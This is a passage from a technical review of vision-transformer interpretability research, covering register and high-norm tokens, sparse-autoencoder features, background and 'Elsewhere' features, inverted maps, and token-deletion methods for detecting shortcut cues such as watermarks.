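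Captions are poor evidence of what an artifact token contains, because Gemma 3 describes the pixels under the token, and artifact tokens in larger models usually lie over plain background. If a sky token stored the type of airliner shown elsewhere in the photograph, its caption would still describe blue sky. Varma and colleagues also mapped the activations themselves into CLIP's space and found similar groups, which is better evidence because it does not depend on the pixels alone.

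Their main causal test removes a token's five most active SAE features, decodes the rest and puts the result back into the model. They measure how far the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations falls. As controls, they repeat the test with SAEs trained on all the tokens of each model.

| Tokens the SAE was trained on | Five most active features removed | Five least active features removed |
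|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. But removing the least active register features does almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the damage hardly depends on which features are removed.

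The way the test works could explain this. According to the paper's summary of the training, each SAE keeps six features active per token. If the "least active" features are the weakest five of those six, they share four features with the strongest five. If they come from the rest of the dictionary, they were already zero, so removing them changes nothing. The damage would then come from replacing the registers with the SAE's imperfect copies, which have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. Using the copies with no features removed would measure this effect directly.

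Varma and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the removed features is not the main cause. Replacing one register with its mean barely changed the similarity, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. They suggest that the registers act as a shared buffer that can lose one register but not two.

This seems to conflict with Parodi and colleagues' results for the same model size, where averaging all four registers hardly affected classification or segmentation. The difference may come from the measures used. If replacing the registers shifts every patch token by the same vector, cosine similarity can fall sharply, but a linear probe trained on the shifted tokens can compensate.

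The high-norm tokens may have a small effect because of the choice of model. Darcet and colleagues saw no artifacts in DINOv2-S, so these tokens may be ordinary patch tokens, in which case removing a few of their features should have little effect on the rest of the image.

Smaller models may still have artifacts before the last layer, since Ro and colleagues found DINOv2-B tokens with norms above 100 in the second-to-last layer. Repeating the SAE comparison on DINOv2-g, where token norms fall into two widely separated groups, would be a much better test of the texture hypothesis. For now, there is stronger evidence that artifact tokens hold image-level information than that they encode texture, because it comes from models that clearly have artifacts.

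### From a class-token feature back to the patches

A class-token feature is closer to the model's output than a patch feature, but has no map. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, connect the two in DINOv3-L. They train one SAE with 4,096 features on the final class token and another with 16,384 on the patch tokens one layer earlier. They trace a class-token feature as follows:

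1. Calculate the gradient *g*ₚ, which shows how the feature's activation would change with each patch token *p*. Keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length.
2. For each patch feature *k*, multiply the gradient by the feature's direction to get its sensitivity, *q*ₚₖ = *g*ₚ · *w*ₖ.
3. Score the patch feature by Σₚ |*z*ₚₖ*q*ₚₖ|, where *z*ₚₖ is its activation, and keep the features with the highest scores.

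A patch feature with an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.2 adds 2 to its score, while one with a sensitivity of 0.5 that is absent from the image adds nothing. Ranking by sensitivity alone would make the method choose mostly absent features. With 128 patch features ranked this way, 96% were inactive in all the selected patches.

Gu and colleagues tested the ranking by changing patch features and measuring the effect on the class-token feature. Changing the highest-ranked features shifted it by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. The highest-ranked features also received larger edits, but their effect relative to edit size was still about ten times that of the random features. In the examples they show, the top patch feature is an "Elsewhere" feature, which is weakest on the object and stronger around it.

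They also turn the edited tokens back into a picture, using a separate decoder trained to reconstruct images from patch tokens. This can show what a feature means when its map is ambiguous. For example, a feature active on birds' tails might represent pale feathers, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white in the decoded pictures without changing the pose.

For a single patch feature, the edit moves each selected token along the feature's direction:

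*h*′ₚ = *h*ₚ + (*γ* − 1)*z*ₚₖ*w*ₖ

Setting *γ* to 0 removes the feature, and setting *γ* to 2 doubles it. The formula changes the original token instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so it avoids the reconstruction error that complicates Varma and colleagues' test. For a class-token feature, the edit combines the directions of the highest-ranked patch features, each weighted by its sensitivity.

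Gu and colleagues measured how much the pictures help by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. On a collection of bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the images that activated the feature most. Adding low-activation images raised this to 73.0%, and adding the decoded edits as well raised it to 74.8%. The edits improved accuracy further in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, though the low-activation images helped more.

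Decoding also shows that some edits work only inside the network. When Gu and colleagues moved the patch tokens directly along the gradient, the class-token feature changed by 342.5, but it fell by 18.5 when they decoded the edited tokens into a picture and ran that picture through DINOv3. An edit of the same size built from 256 patch features changed the class-token feature by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 in the new picture. The decoder could not turn the gradient-edited tokens into a picture with the intended feature.

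The edits are still imprecise. When Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened a class-token feature through its patch features, the feature changed in the intended direction in the decoded picture 87.0% of the time. For single patch features, the rate was 64.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A decoded edit could show whether a class-token feature represents a suspected watermark or something that often appears with it, but not that the watermark's signal reached the class token from the highlighted patches. The tracing covers only the last layer and leaves the class token and registers unchanged, so it misses any signal that entered them earlier. The patch tokens it starts from have already passed through all but one of the model's layers, so the signal may have moved to another patch by then.

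## Signals in the background: shortcut or relocated object information

Suppose a map of a horse photograph is brightest over the grass. The model may rely on the grass pixels, because horses often stand on grass. It may instead have copied information about the horse into the grass tokens. Or the mapped feature may mean roughly "there is a horse in this image, but not at this patch". All three can produce the same map, but only reliance on the grass pixels would be a shortcut.

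### How often the top patch lies on the object

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often maps point away from the object. Their Patch Score is the cosine similarity between a patch token and the class token at the output. Convolutional networks have no class token, so there they use the average over all positions instead. Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object. They calculated it on ImageNet validation images with one annotated object and compared vision transformers with ResNet, a standard convolutional network:

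| Training signal | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Agreement between crops (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| Matching text (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers remove the large norms but lower Point-in-Box slightly. The original DINO has no high-norm tokens and still scores 26 points lower than a ResNet trained the same way. Large norms therefore don't explain why the top patch so often misses the object.

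A randomly chosen patch would score roughly 36 on this measure, because the object fills 35.8% of the image in an average category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The vision transformers score only a little higher, so their top patch seems to be nearly unrelated to the object's position rather than consistently outside the object.

The Patch Score measures how similar the class token is to each patch token, not how much it attends to them, although Shi and colleagues describe the score as showing where the class token "looks". Marouani and colleagues found that the normalisation layer before attention separates the two types of token, so a class token and a patch token can be nearly parallel at the end of one layer and exchange very little information in the next.

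### Masking the patches with the highest scores

To test whether the model relies on the high-scoring patches, Shi and colleagues masked them in the input image and reran a label-supervised ViT-B/16. Accuracy did not fall even when they masked the highest-scoring half, and in some cases it rose by up to 1.2%. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, accuracy dropped by up to 60% once 70% of the patches were masked. The pixels the model relies on are mostly in the patches that least resemble its summary of the image.

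Shi and colleagues call the background patches "shortcuts", and their introduction cites the masking result as support for the idea that the model relies on them. The result is evidence against this, because masking the high-scoring patches should have lowered accuracy if the model depended on a shortcut feature in them, such as a pasture. The result fits much better with the conclusion of their more detailed discussion, that information about the object has spread into the background tokens. On that reading, the model still relies on the object and uses the background tokens to store information about it. The word "shortcut" then describes an easy solution that the network found during training, not something in the photographs.

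However, the average over ImageNet can hide exceptions. Suppose the model relies on a watermark in a high-scoring patch in 20 of 1,000 images. Masking makes it wrong on those 20, but right on 32 others by removing distracting clutter. Accuracy would still rise by 1.2 points. The test also left the object visible, so it could not detect a background cue that the model uses only when the object is hard to recognise.

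### What the background tokens contain

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, measured how much of the category information in background tokens depends on the object. They applied the classifier's final weight matrix, which is normally used only on the class token, to every patch token of a ViT-B/32 and counted the tokens for which the correct category scored highest. In the last layer, the correct category scored highest for 71.91% of tokens on the object and 56.24% of tokens in the background.

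Patch tokens reach these rates only when they can attend to one another. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between different patches, the overall rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference, so the patches do not get their category information from that token.

Removing the object's tokens from the input lowered the rate for background tokens from 56.24% to 38.68%, a loss of almost a third. The lost part depended on the object, as copying would predict, but the rest remained without it, so the background also provides evidence of its own. Some of this evidence may be the object's outline, because the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings and leave a gap in the shape of the object. A grass token can therefore hold both copied information about the horse and a real association between grass and horses.

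Copies of object information in the background cannot always replace the original. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, studied systems in which a language model reads the patch tokens of an image encoder. They replaced selected tokens with an average token after the encoder had finished, when any copying would already have happened. To rule out guesses from context, they kept only images in which every model recognised the object at first but no longer did after the researchers replaced it with realistic background.

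| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B (% of objects named) | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| The object's (about 8% in LLaVA) | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Random, 8% | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.1 |
| High-norm | 59.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 |

Replacing the object's own tokens would have done little harm if the background had contained a complete copy of the object's information that the language model could read. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion with a similar test. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's score further, to 11.3%, so some of the information had spread to the immediate neighbours.

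The LLaVA result does not contradict the masking result, because a class token and a language model may use different tokens. The models also differ, since LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model, whereas Shi and colleagues masked patches for a label-supervised classifier. But the LLaVA result does limit the storage explanation, because object information found in the background may also remain in the object's own tokens.

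### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues propose that object information gets into the background through what they call lazy aggregation. Image-level labels don't identify which patches matter, most patches in a typical photograph show background, and attention lets every patch take in information from every other patch. They suggest that the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to spread information about the object over the background tokens and collect it from there.

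They tested two parts of this explanation by changing the architecture. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels on a side reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. Window attention limited how far information could travel by restricting each patch's attention to patches in the same small window.

| Model | Change | ImageNet (%) | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | None | 62 | 44 |
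| ViT-Base | Larger patches | 55 | 52 |
| ViT-Small | None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| ViT-Small | Window attention in 4 layers | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| ViT-Small | Window attention in all layers | 63.9 | 59.8 |

The window-attention results support the idea that long-range attention moves object information into the background. Removing that attention from every layer also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 8.4 points. The results with larger patches are weaker evidence. If fewer tokens show background, even a randomly chosen token will lie on the object more often, which could account for much of the 8-point gain.

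Shi and colleagues also tracked a ViT-B/16 through training. Its accuracy rose steadily while Point-in-Box barely moved, from about 42 to 44. They conclude that object information spreads into the background from the start. But a network with random weights would probably also score close to chance, and it has no object information to spread. A flat curve near chance therefore cannot show when the copying begins. Probing the background tokens at several stages of training, with the object visible and then covered, would be a better test.

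The curve helps distinguish this problem from artifact tokens, which appear only partway through DINOv2's training. It does not rule out a gradual loss of locality like the one Siméoni and colleagues saw in DINOv3, because Point-in-Box depends only on which patch ranks first, not on how similar the tokens are overall.

### Pooling from selected patches

To counter lazy aggregation, Shi and colleagues designed LaSt-ViT, short for LazyStrike ViT. It builds the image-level vector from selected patches during training:

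1. Treat the coordinates of each final patch token as a sequence, and smooth it with a Fourier transform that keeps mainly the slow changes.
2. Give each coordinate a stability score, which is high if smoothing hardly changes its value.
3. For each coordinate, average the original values of the *K* patches with the highest scores.

If *x*ᵢⱼ is coordinate *j* of patch *i* and *x̂*ᵢⱼ is its smoothed value, the score is

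*S*ᵢⱼ = *x̂*ᵢⱼ / (|*x̂*ᵢⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ| + *ε*), where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A value of 2.0 scores about 19 if smoothing changes it to 1.9, but about 1 if smoothing changes it to 1.0. Shi and colleagues expect object patches to be more stable because their content is more uniform.

Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 in the label-supervised model, from about 45 to 69.7 in DINO, and from 39.8 to 50.1 in CLIP. DINO and CLIP came close to the matching ResNets, but the label-supervised model remained 13 points behind. The high norms also disappeared. With CLIP ViT-L/14, segmentation by matching patch tokens to category names improved from 17.1 to 72.4 mIoU on one version of the VOC benchmark.

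A comparison of pooling methods in a text-supervised ViT-B/16 helps to explain these gains:

| How the model forms the image-level vector | ImageNet (%) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Largest value of each coordinate (max pooling) | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 196 (all patches) | 55.3 | 13.5 |

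Averaging all 196 patches gives almost no improvement in segmentation, although it also makes the training objective act directly on the patch tokens. The gain comes from selecting patches, and max pooling achieves most of it without a smoothing step. The stability score may work partly for the same reason as max pooling, since it favours large positive values. It is unclear why smoothing should find objects, because the order of the coordinates has no meaning in an ordinary transformer and training would first have to give it one. The main advantage of LaSt-ViT over max pooling is that it avoids the loss of classification accuracy.

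### Inverted maps without copying

A map can also favour the background because of how the model encodes its evidence. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied each model's output layer to its patch tokens, much as Vilas and colleagues did. They compared the correct category's average score on object patches with its average score on background patches. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between the patch and a sentence naming the object.

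| Model | Object scores higher (% of images) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| DINOv2-L with registers | 41.1 | 93.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 75.6 | 93.1 |
| DINOv2-g with registers | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | – |

ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 have the same basic design, are trained on labels and are about equally accurate. Yet their maps are nearly always opposites. Registers make the map match the object more often in DINOv2-g and less often in DINOv2-L. All the CLIP models that Schaffer and colleagues tested had inverted maps, including 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes and training lengths.

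Earlier work treated CLIP's inverted maps as a defect. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) attributed the inversion to the pooling step, which shifts features to the opposite regions. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found the same inversion in CLIP's convolutional versions, so it is not specific to vision transformers.

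Schaffer and colleagues proved that a model can have an inverted map and still be optimal. For a simple classification task, they constructed a one-layer transformer with many sets of weights that all produce exactly the same outputs. Some of these weights give a map that favours the object, while others give one that favours the background.

Suppose a horse patch provides 3 units of evidence for "horse" and a grass patch provides 1. One network stores these as 3 and 1 and adds them, so its class token receives 4. Another stores −3 and −1, and its attention step multiplies them by −1 before adding them, so its class token also receives 4. A map of the stored values is brighter on the horse in the first network but brighter on the grass in the second, because −1 is greater than −3. Both networks still rely more on the horse patch, without copying information about the horse into the grass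 patch.

In the same group's experiments on synthetic images, networks trained on identical data sometimes produced opposite maps because they started from different random weights. So an investigator can't assume that a map has the right sign just because the same method worked on a similar model.

These results also complicate Shi and colleagues' account. In most of the label-supervised models, the object has a higher category score than the background, even though the patch with the highest Patch Score is on the object less than half the time. The category score depends on one direction in the token, while the Patch Score compares the whole vector with the class token, including parts unrelated to the category. A grass token may therefore resemble the class token overall and still contain less evidence for "horse" than a token on the horse.

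### "Elsewhere" features

Fel and colleagues found SAE features that are active nearly everywhere around an object but not on the object itself, which they call "Elsewhere" features. They ranked SAE features by their importance to a linear ImageNet classifier on DINOv2-B, multiplying each feature's average activation by the classifier's weight on its direction. For several categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three was an "Elsewhere" feature.

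A feature for grass would look similar in a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn. To tell the two apart, Fel and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and reruns the model, here 8,000 times per map. A location's importance is the feature's average activation over the runs in which that location stayed visible. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and each patch is visible in half of the runs, independently of the others. The rabbit patch then gets an importance of 5, and every grass patch gets 2.5.

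RISE consistently identified the animal as the most important region, even though the feature was active outside it. When the animal was hidden, the feature stopped activating. The feature therefore seems to encode that the object is present elsewhere in the image, rather than to detect background.

Such a feature can help DINOv2's classifier partly because the classifier uses the average of the patch tokens along with the class token. A signal on a hundred background tokens can contribute more to that average than one on ten object tokens. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence also makes the model more robust when something partly hides the object, but they do not test this.

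Fel and colleagues warn that heatmaps for these features can falsely suggest that a model relies on the background. If the heatmap covers the lawn and the classifier gives the feature a large positive weight for "rabbit", an auditor could easily conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass, and might recommend collecting photographs of rabbits on other backgrounds. If the feature works as Fel and colleagues describe, it would activate just as strongly around a rabbit on snow, and the new photographs would address a problem that did not exist. Gu and colleagues also found an "Elsewhere" feature in DINOv3-L, so the risk isn't limited to one model.

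Other features are active in the background but avoid the object less systematically. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features of CLIP ViT-L/14 back to the input patches with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the tracing attributed this activity to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose location did not match their cause were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% of those checked at layer 22.

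Han and colleagues also started from a blank image and restored patches in order of importance. Restoring the patches that their tracing method ranked highest reactivated a feature more effectively than restoring the patches where the feature had been most active. This held even for ordinary local features, though the difference was smaller.

### Comparing the map with the effect of removing pixels

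To tell storage from evidence, an investigator needs two measurements at each place: how active the feature is there, and how much the category's score changes when something covers the pixels. Suppose a classifier for horses has learned to use a photographer's stamp, and the investigator maps one of its important features:

| Place | Feature's activation | Change in the "horse" score when covered | Interpretation |
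|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | High | Large drop | The pixels are evidence, and the signal is stored where they are. |
| Sky | High | None | The model does not need these pixels. The token may store information from elsewhere, or the feature may mean "not here, but present". |
| Stamp | Low | Large drop | The pixels are evidence, but their signal is stored at another place or in another feature. |
| Grass | Low | None | There is no sign that the model uses or stores anything here for this category. |

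A place with high activation and a large drop points to a shortcut only if it shows something that is not part of the object. If the stamp had also been bright on the map, it would have been the easiest kind of shortcut to find. Because it was not, someone using only the map would investigate the sky and miss the stamp.

An investigator can trace the source of the sky token's signal by covering the other regions of the image one at a time and watching the feature's activation over the sky. If the activation falls when the stamp is covered, the sky is storing information about the stamp. If it falls when the horse is covered, the signal is either a copy or an "Elsewhere" feature. The activation on the horse helps distinguish the two, since an "Elsewhere" feature should be close to zero there. If covering each region alone doesn't lower the activation, the signal may depend on several regions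 at once, or the map may reflect an inverted encoding.

Covering the stamp may remove the feature but leave the category's score unchanged. In that case, the model detects the stamp but doesn't need it for this prediction. To learn whether later layers use what the sky token stores, the investigator has to overwrite the token itself, because the token can still store information when the sky's pixels are covered.

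If covering a suspicious place doesn't change the score, the model may still be using the cue there, because another cue can substitute for it. For example, if a photograph has a stamp in each of two corners, covering either one may leave the score the same, while covering both lowers it. The investigator should therefore also cover suspicious places together, and cover the object while leaving the background visible. As with other deletion tests, the result should hold for several realistic ways of filling the covered areas.

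## Removing tokens to locate shortcut features in natural images

Covering part of a photograph shows whether a model relies on the pixels there, but the result can depend on what replaces them. With a vision transformer, a researcher can avoid replacing anything by deleting some of the patch tokens after the model has cut the image into patches and added position embeddings. Attention works on any number of tokens, and the remaining ones keep their original position embeddings. A convolutional network doesn't allow this because its filters slide over a complete grid of pixels and need a value at every position.

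### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "missingness bias" to errors caused by what replaces the removed pixels rather than by their loss. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting the tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. With half of each image removed, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread about evenly across the categories, and when a prediction changed, the new category was usually related to the old one.

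The bias can make an explanation useless. LIME, a common explanation method, repeatedly removes random regions of an image and fits a linear model that gives each region a score. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50, filling the removed regions with one of eight colours. The top regions for different colours overlapped barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out LIME's top regions changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones. When they used ViT-S and deleted tokens instead, removing LIME's top regions affected predictions much more than removing random ones.

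Other remedies have drawbacks. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise a fully blurred photograph, so blurring leaves some information in the image. Training ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also helped, but it produces a different model from the one under investigation. Deletion explains only part of the transformer's advantage, since ViT-S was already much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, and deletion reduced the bias further.

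Leaving patches out is not always neutral, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each category before and after the removal. If *q*ᵧ is the share of predictions for category *y* on complete images and *p*ᵧ the share afterwards, the bias is

Σᵧ *p*ᵧ log(*p*ᵧ / *q*ᵧ).

The bias is zero if the share of predictions in each class stays the same. If a model's predictions go from 50% "tumour" and 50% "healthy" to 20% and 80%, the bias is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. On one of three medical image datasets, a ViT-B/16 had a bias of 0.170 when black patches replaced the missing ones, and still 0.150 when its attention ignored the missing patches. Adding a linear correction to the model's outputs lowered the bias to 0.0088.

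Some of that shift toward "healthy" may be reasonable, because random removal sometimes hides the tumour. The experiments also removed up to fifteen sixteenths of an image. Deleting one patch out of 196 should disturb the model far less.

### One token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete single tokens to look for shortcuts:

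1. Run a ViT-B/16 on the whole image and record its confidence *ŷ*, the probability it gives to the correct category.
2. Delete patch token *k* from the input, run the model again and record the new confidence *ŷ*₋ₖ.
3. Calculate the token's influence, Δₖ = *ŷ* − *ŷ*₋ₖ.
4. Restore the token and repeat for the other patches, which takes 197 runs in all.
5. Compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with the tokens outside it.

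Unlike a map of norms or feature activations, the resulting map directly measures how the output depends on each patch.

Kang and colleagues summarise each map with two ratios. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) is the mean influence outside the box divided by the mean influence inside it. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) uses the largest influence outside and the largest inside:

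A-TSI = mean(Δ outside) / mean(Δ inside)

M-TSI = max(Δ outside) / max(Δ inside)

A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box have more influence by that measure. Suppose four tokens cover the object and twelve cover the rest of the image:

| Influences inside the box | Influences outside the box | A-TSI | M-TSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | One of 0.06, eleven of 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
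| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | Twelve of 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The upper row could represent a small watermark. Its one influential token has three times the influence of any token on the object, but the eleven zeros lower the average, so only the maximum index reveals the watermark. The lower row could represent a faint pattern across the whole background, which only the average index reveals. An investigator therefore needs both indices to find both kinds of shortcut.

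Dividing one influence by another hides how large they are. Influences of 0.0006 outside and 0.0002 inside also give a maximum index of 3, although neither token matters much. Deleting a token can also raise confidence, so positive and negative influences inside the box may nearly cancel and make the average index very large or negative. On images that all the tested models classified correctly, deleting the most influential token lowered confidence by an average of only 0.06 in a label-supervised model, 0.05 in DINO and 0.03 in MAE.

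### ImageNet results by training method

The three models share the ViT-B/16 architecture but differ in how they were trained. Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 validation images in which the box covered more than 160 patches. They divided the rest into 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one model got wrong.

| Images | Index | Label-supervised | DINO | MAE |
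|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

DINO relies least on patches outside the box in every row, yet Shi and colleagues found that the DINO patch token most similar to the class token lies outside the object's box in more than half of images. These results are compatible because similarity concerns what the tokens contain, while removal tests which patches the prediction needs. The comparison includes only one model for each training method, so other differences between the training runs could contribute to the gap.

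Kang and colleagues conclude that models rely less on spurious features in images they classify correctly. The maximum index supports this for all three models, but the average index is slightly higher for correct images in the label-supervised model and clearly higher in MAE. A model that misclassifies an image also tends to give the correct category a low probability. The influences are then small, so noise can easily dominate their ratio. This could help explain why the maximum index was highest for wrong answers given with less than 25% confidence.

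The size of the object also affects the maximum index. In the label-supervised model, the index averaged 0.88 on correctly classified images whose boxes covered up to 40 patches and 0.51 on those with boxes of 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum index is better at detecting shortcuts when the object is small. Part of the difference could be due to chance. If a box covers 20 patches and influence is distributed at random, the most influential of the 196 tokens will lie outside the box 90% of the time. Shuffling each map's influences across the patches would give the index expected by chance for each box size.

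Computing an influence map requires running the model 197 times per image, so Kang and colleagues checked whether an attention map could replace it. On correctly classified images, the correlation between the maximum index computed from the attention map and the one computed from the influence map was 0.61 for DINO, but only 0.31 for the label-supervised model and 0.29 for MAE. Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients, did worse, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.33. An attention map is therefore a poor guide to which patches affect the prediction in two of the three models.

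### Categories and cues with high scores

Among the correctly classified images, "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck" were the three categories with the highest average maximum index in every model, with averages from 2.56 to 4.99. "Geyser", "alp", "rapeseed", "basketball" and "volleyball" were also near the top in one or more models.

Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images to find out why. In some, the influential tokens covered a watermark, which is the kind of shortcut the method is meant to find. Most of the causes they list are different:

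- The box may be inconsistent. In one photograph of rapeseed it surrounds a few plants, and in another it surrounds the whole field.
- Other objects often accompany the labelled one. In sports photographs, the models tend to focus on the players, their uniforms or their helmets.
- The object may be tiny. A ball sometimes fits inside a single patch, which leaves the model to infer the category from the scene.
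- Two categories may have nearly identical photographs. Pictures labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can both show a whole keyboard.

Watermarks and inconsistent boxes can produce the same score, so a high index is a reason to inspect an image, not proof that the model used a shortcut. Kang and colleagues do not report what share of the high scores came from watermarks.

They also tested whether tighter annotations change the results by replacing the boxes in 12,419 images with masks that follow the object's outline. In most cases the index changed by less than 0.05. The maximum index tended to rise, because an influential patch at the edge of the object could now count as outside it, while the average index tended to fall. The index changed more for diagonal or sparse objects, which leave much of their box empty.

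Kang and colleagues also checked token removal against noise. On 4,375 images from 20 categories, they added random noise either to the part that people had marked as the core of the category or to everything else, and took the ratio of the two drops in confidence. This noise index and the token index fell on the same side of 1 for 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the version of the index. This is modest support for the token index, because two methods that each flagged a random fifth of the images would agree on 68% of them by chance.

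### Breast masses

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to a medical task. They fine-tuned the three models to classify invasive breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a collection of mammograms, and reached accuracy close to the best published results. They used the breast as the reference region instead of the object's box. In some images, the influential tokens lay within the breast tissue and both indices were low. In others, areas outside the breast, such as fatty tissue of the chest, influenced the models, and both indices were high.

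These are selected examples, and the study does not report how often each pattern occurred. It also does not test whether the tissue outside the breast misleads the models on mammograms from another source, which would make it a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition. Because the reference region is the whole breast, a misleading cue within the breast would count as legitimate evidence.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

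Nobody knows for certain which cues a model uses on ordinary photographs, so there is no correct answer to check the indices against. Planting a shortcut in the training data provides one. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, did this with small photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles from the CIFAR-10 collection. They added a coloured square to the lower-right corner of some of the dog training images, and trained a separate network for each of 17 percentages of marked dog images, from 0% to 100%.

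They then tested the networks on dogs without the square and on ships with it. Accuracy fell on both as the square became more common in training. The networks soon mistook the ships for dogs, because the square had never appeared on a ship in training, but they could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. Accuracy on a standard test set without squares would therefore have shown little sign of the shortcut over much of the range of square frequencies.

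To locate it, Bacha and George trace a prediction back to regions of the training images. For a test image and a training image, they calculate how each image's loss would change with the network's parameters. The cosine similarity of these two gradients shows whether learning from the training image would help or harm the prediction on the test image:

*S* = cos(∇*L*_test, ∇*L*_train)

The gradient of *S* with respect to the training image's pixels then shows which pixels matter most to this effect. For each percentage, they took five ships with the square and the ten most harmful training images for each ship. They kept the 10% of pixels with the highest values and measured what share fell inside the square. This share rose as the square became more common, so the maps located the shortcut better as the network came to rely on it.

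This experiment used small convolutional networks. Bacha and George also planted a red square on sheep images in a sheep-or-cow task, but the network they used, a ResNet-18, is also convolutional. They used their only transformer, a ViT-B/16, to compare maps visually on ordinary photographs without a planted cue. The results therefore don't directly show whether token removal finds shortcuts in vision transformers.

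The sheep experiment points to a limitation that also applies to token removal. The network misclassified sheep as cows because the test images lacked the red square, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. No method applied only to these images can highlight a square that isn't there. An investigator would have to run token removal on images that contain the suspected cue, such as the training images.

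*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a watermark on zebras in a zebra-or-horse task. It divides each image into 12 segments and ranks them by their relevance to the prediction. When 25% of the training images had the watermark, its segment already ranked about 2.3 on average, although accuracy had changed by only 3.6%. As the watermark became more common, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the change in accuracy reached 50%. By then the classifier labeled every image with a watermark a zebra and every other image a horse. Relevance maps can thus expose a shortcut well before it affects accuracy much, at least when the investigator tests them on watermarked images.

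A comparable test of Kang and colleagues' method would be to train vision transformers on images with a stamp planted at several frequencies and record how often the stamp's token has the greatest influence. Models trained without the stamp would provide the false-alarm rate, which the ImageNet results lack.

### Dividing CLIP's output by head and position

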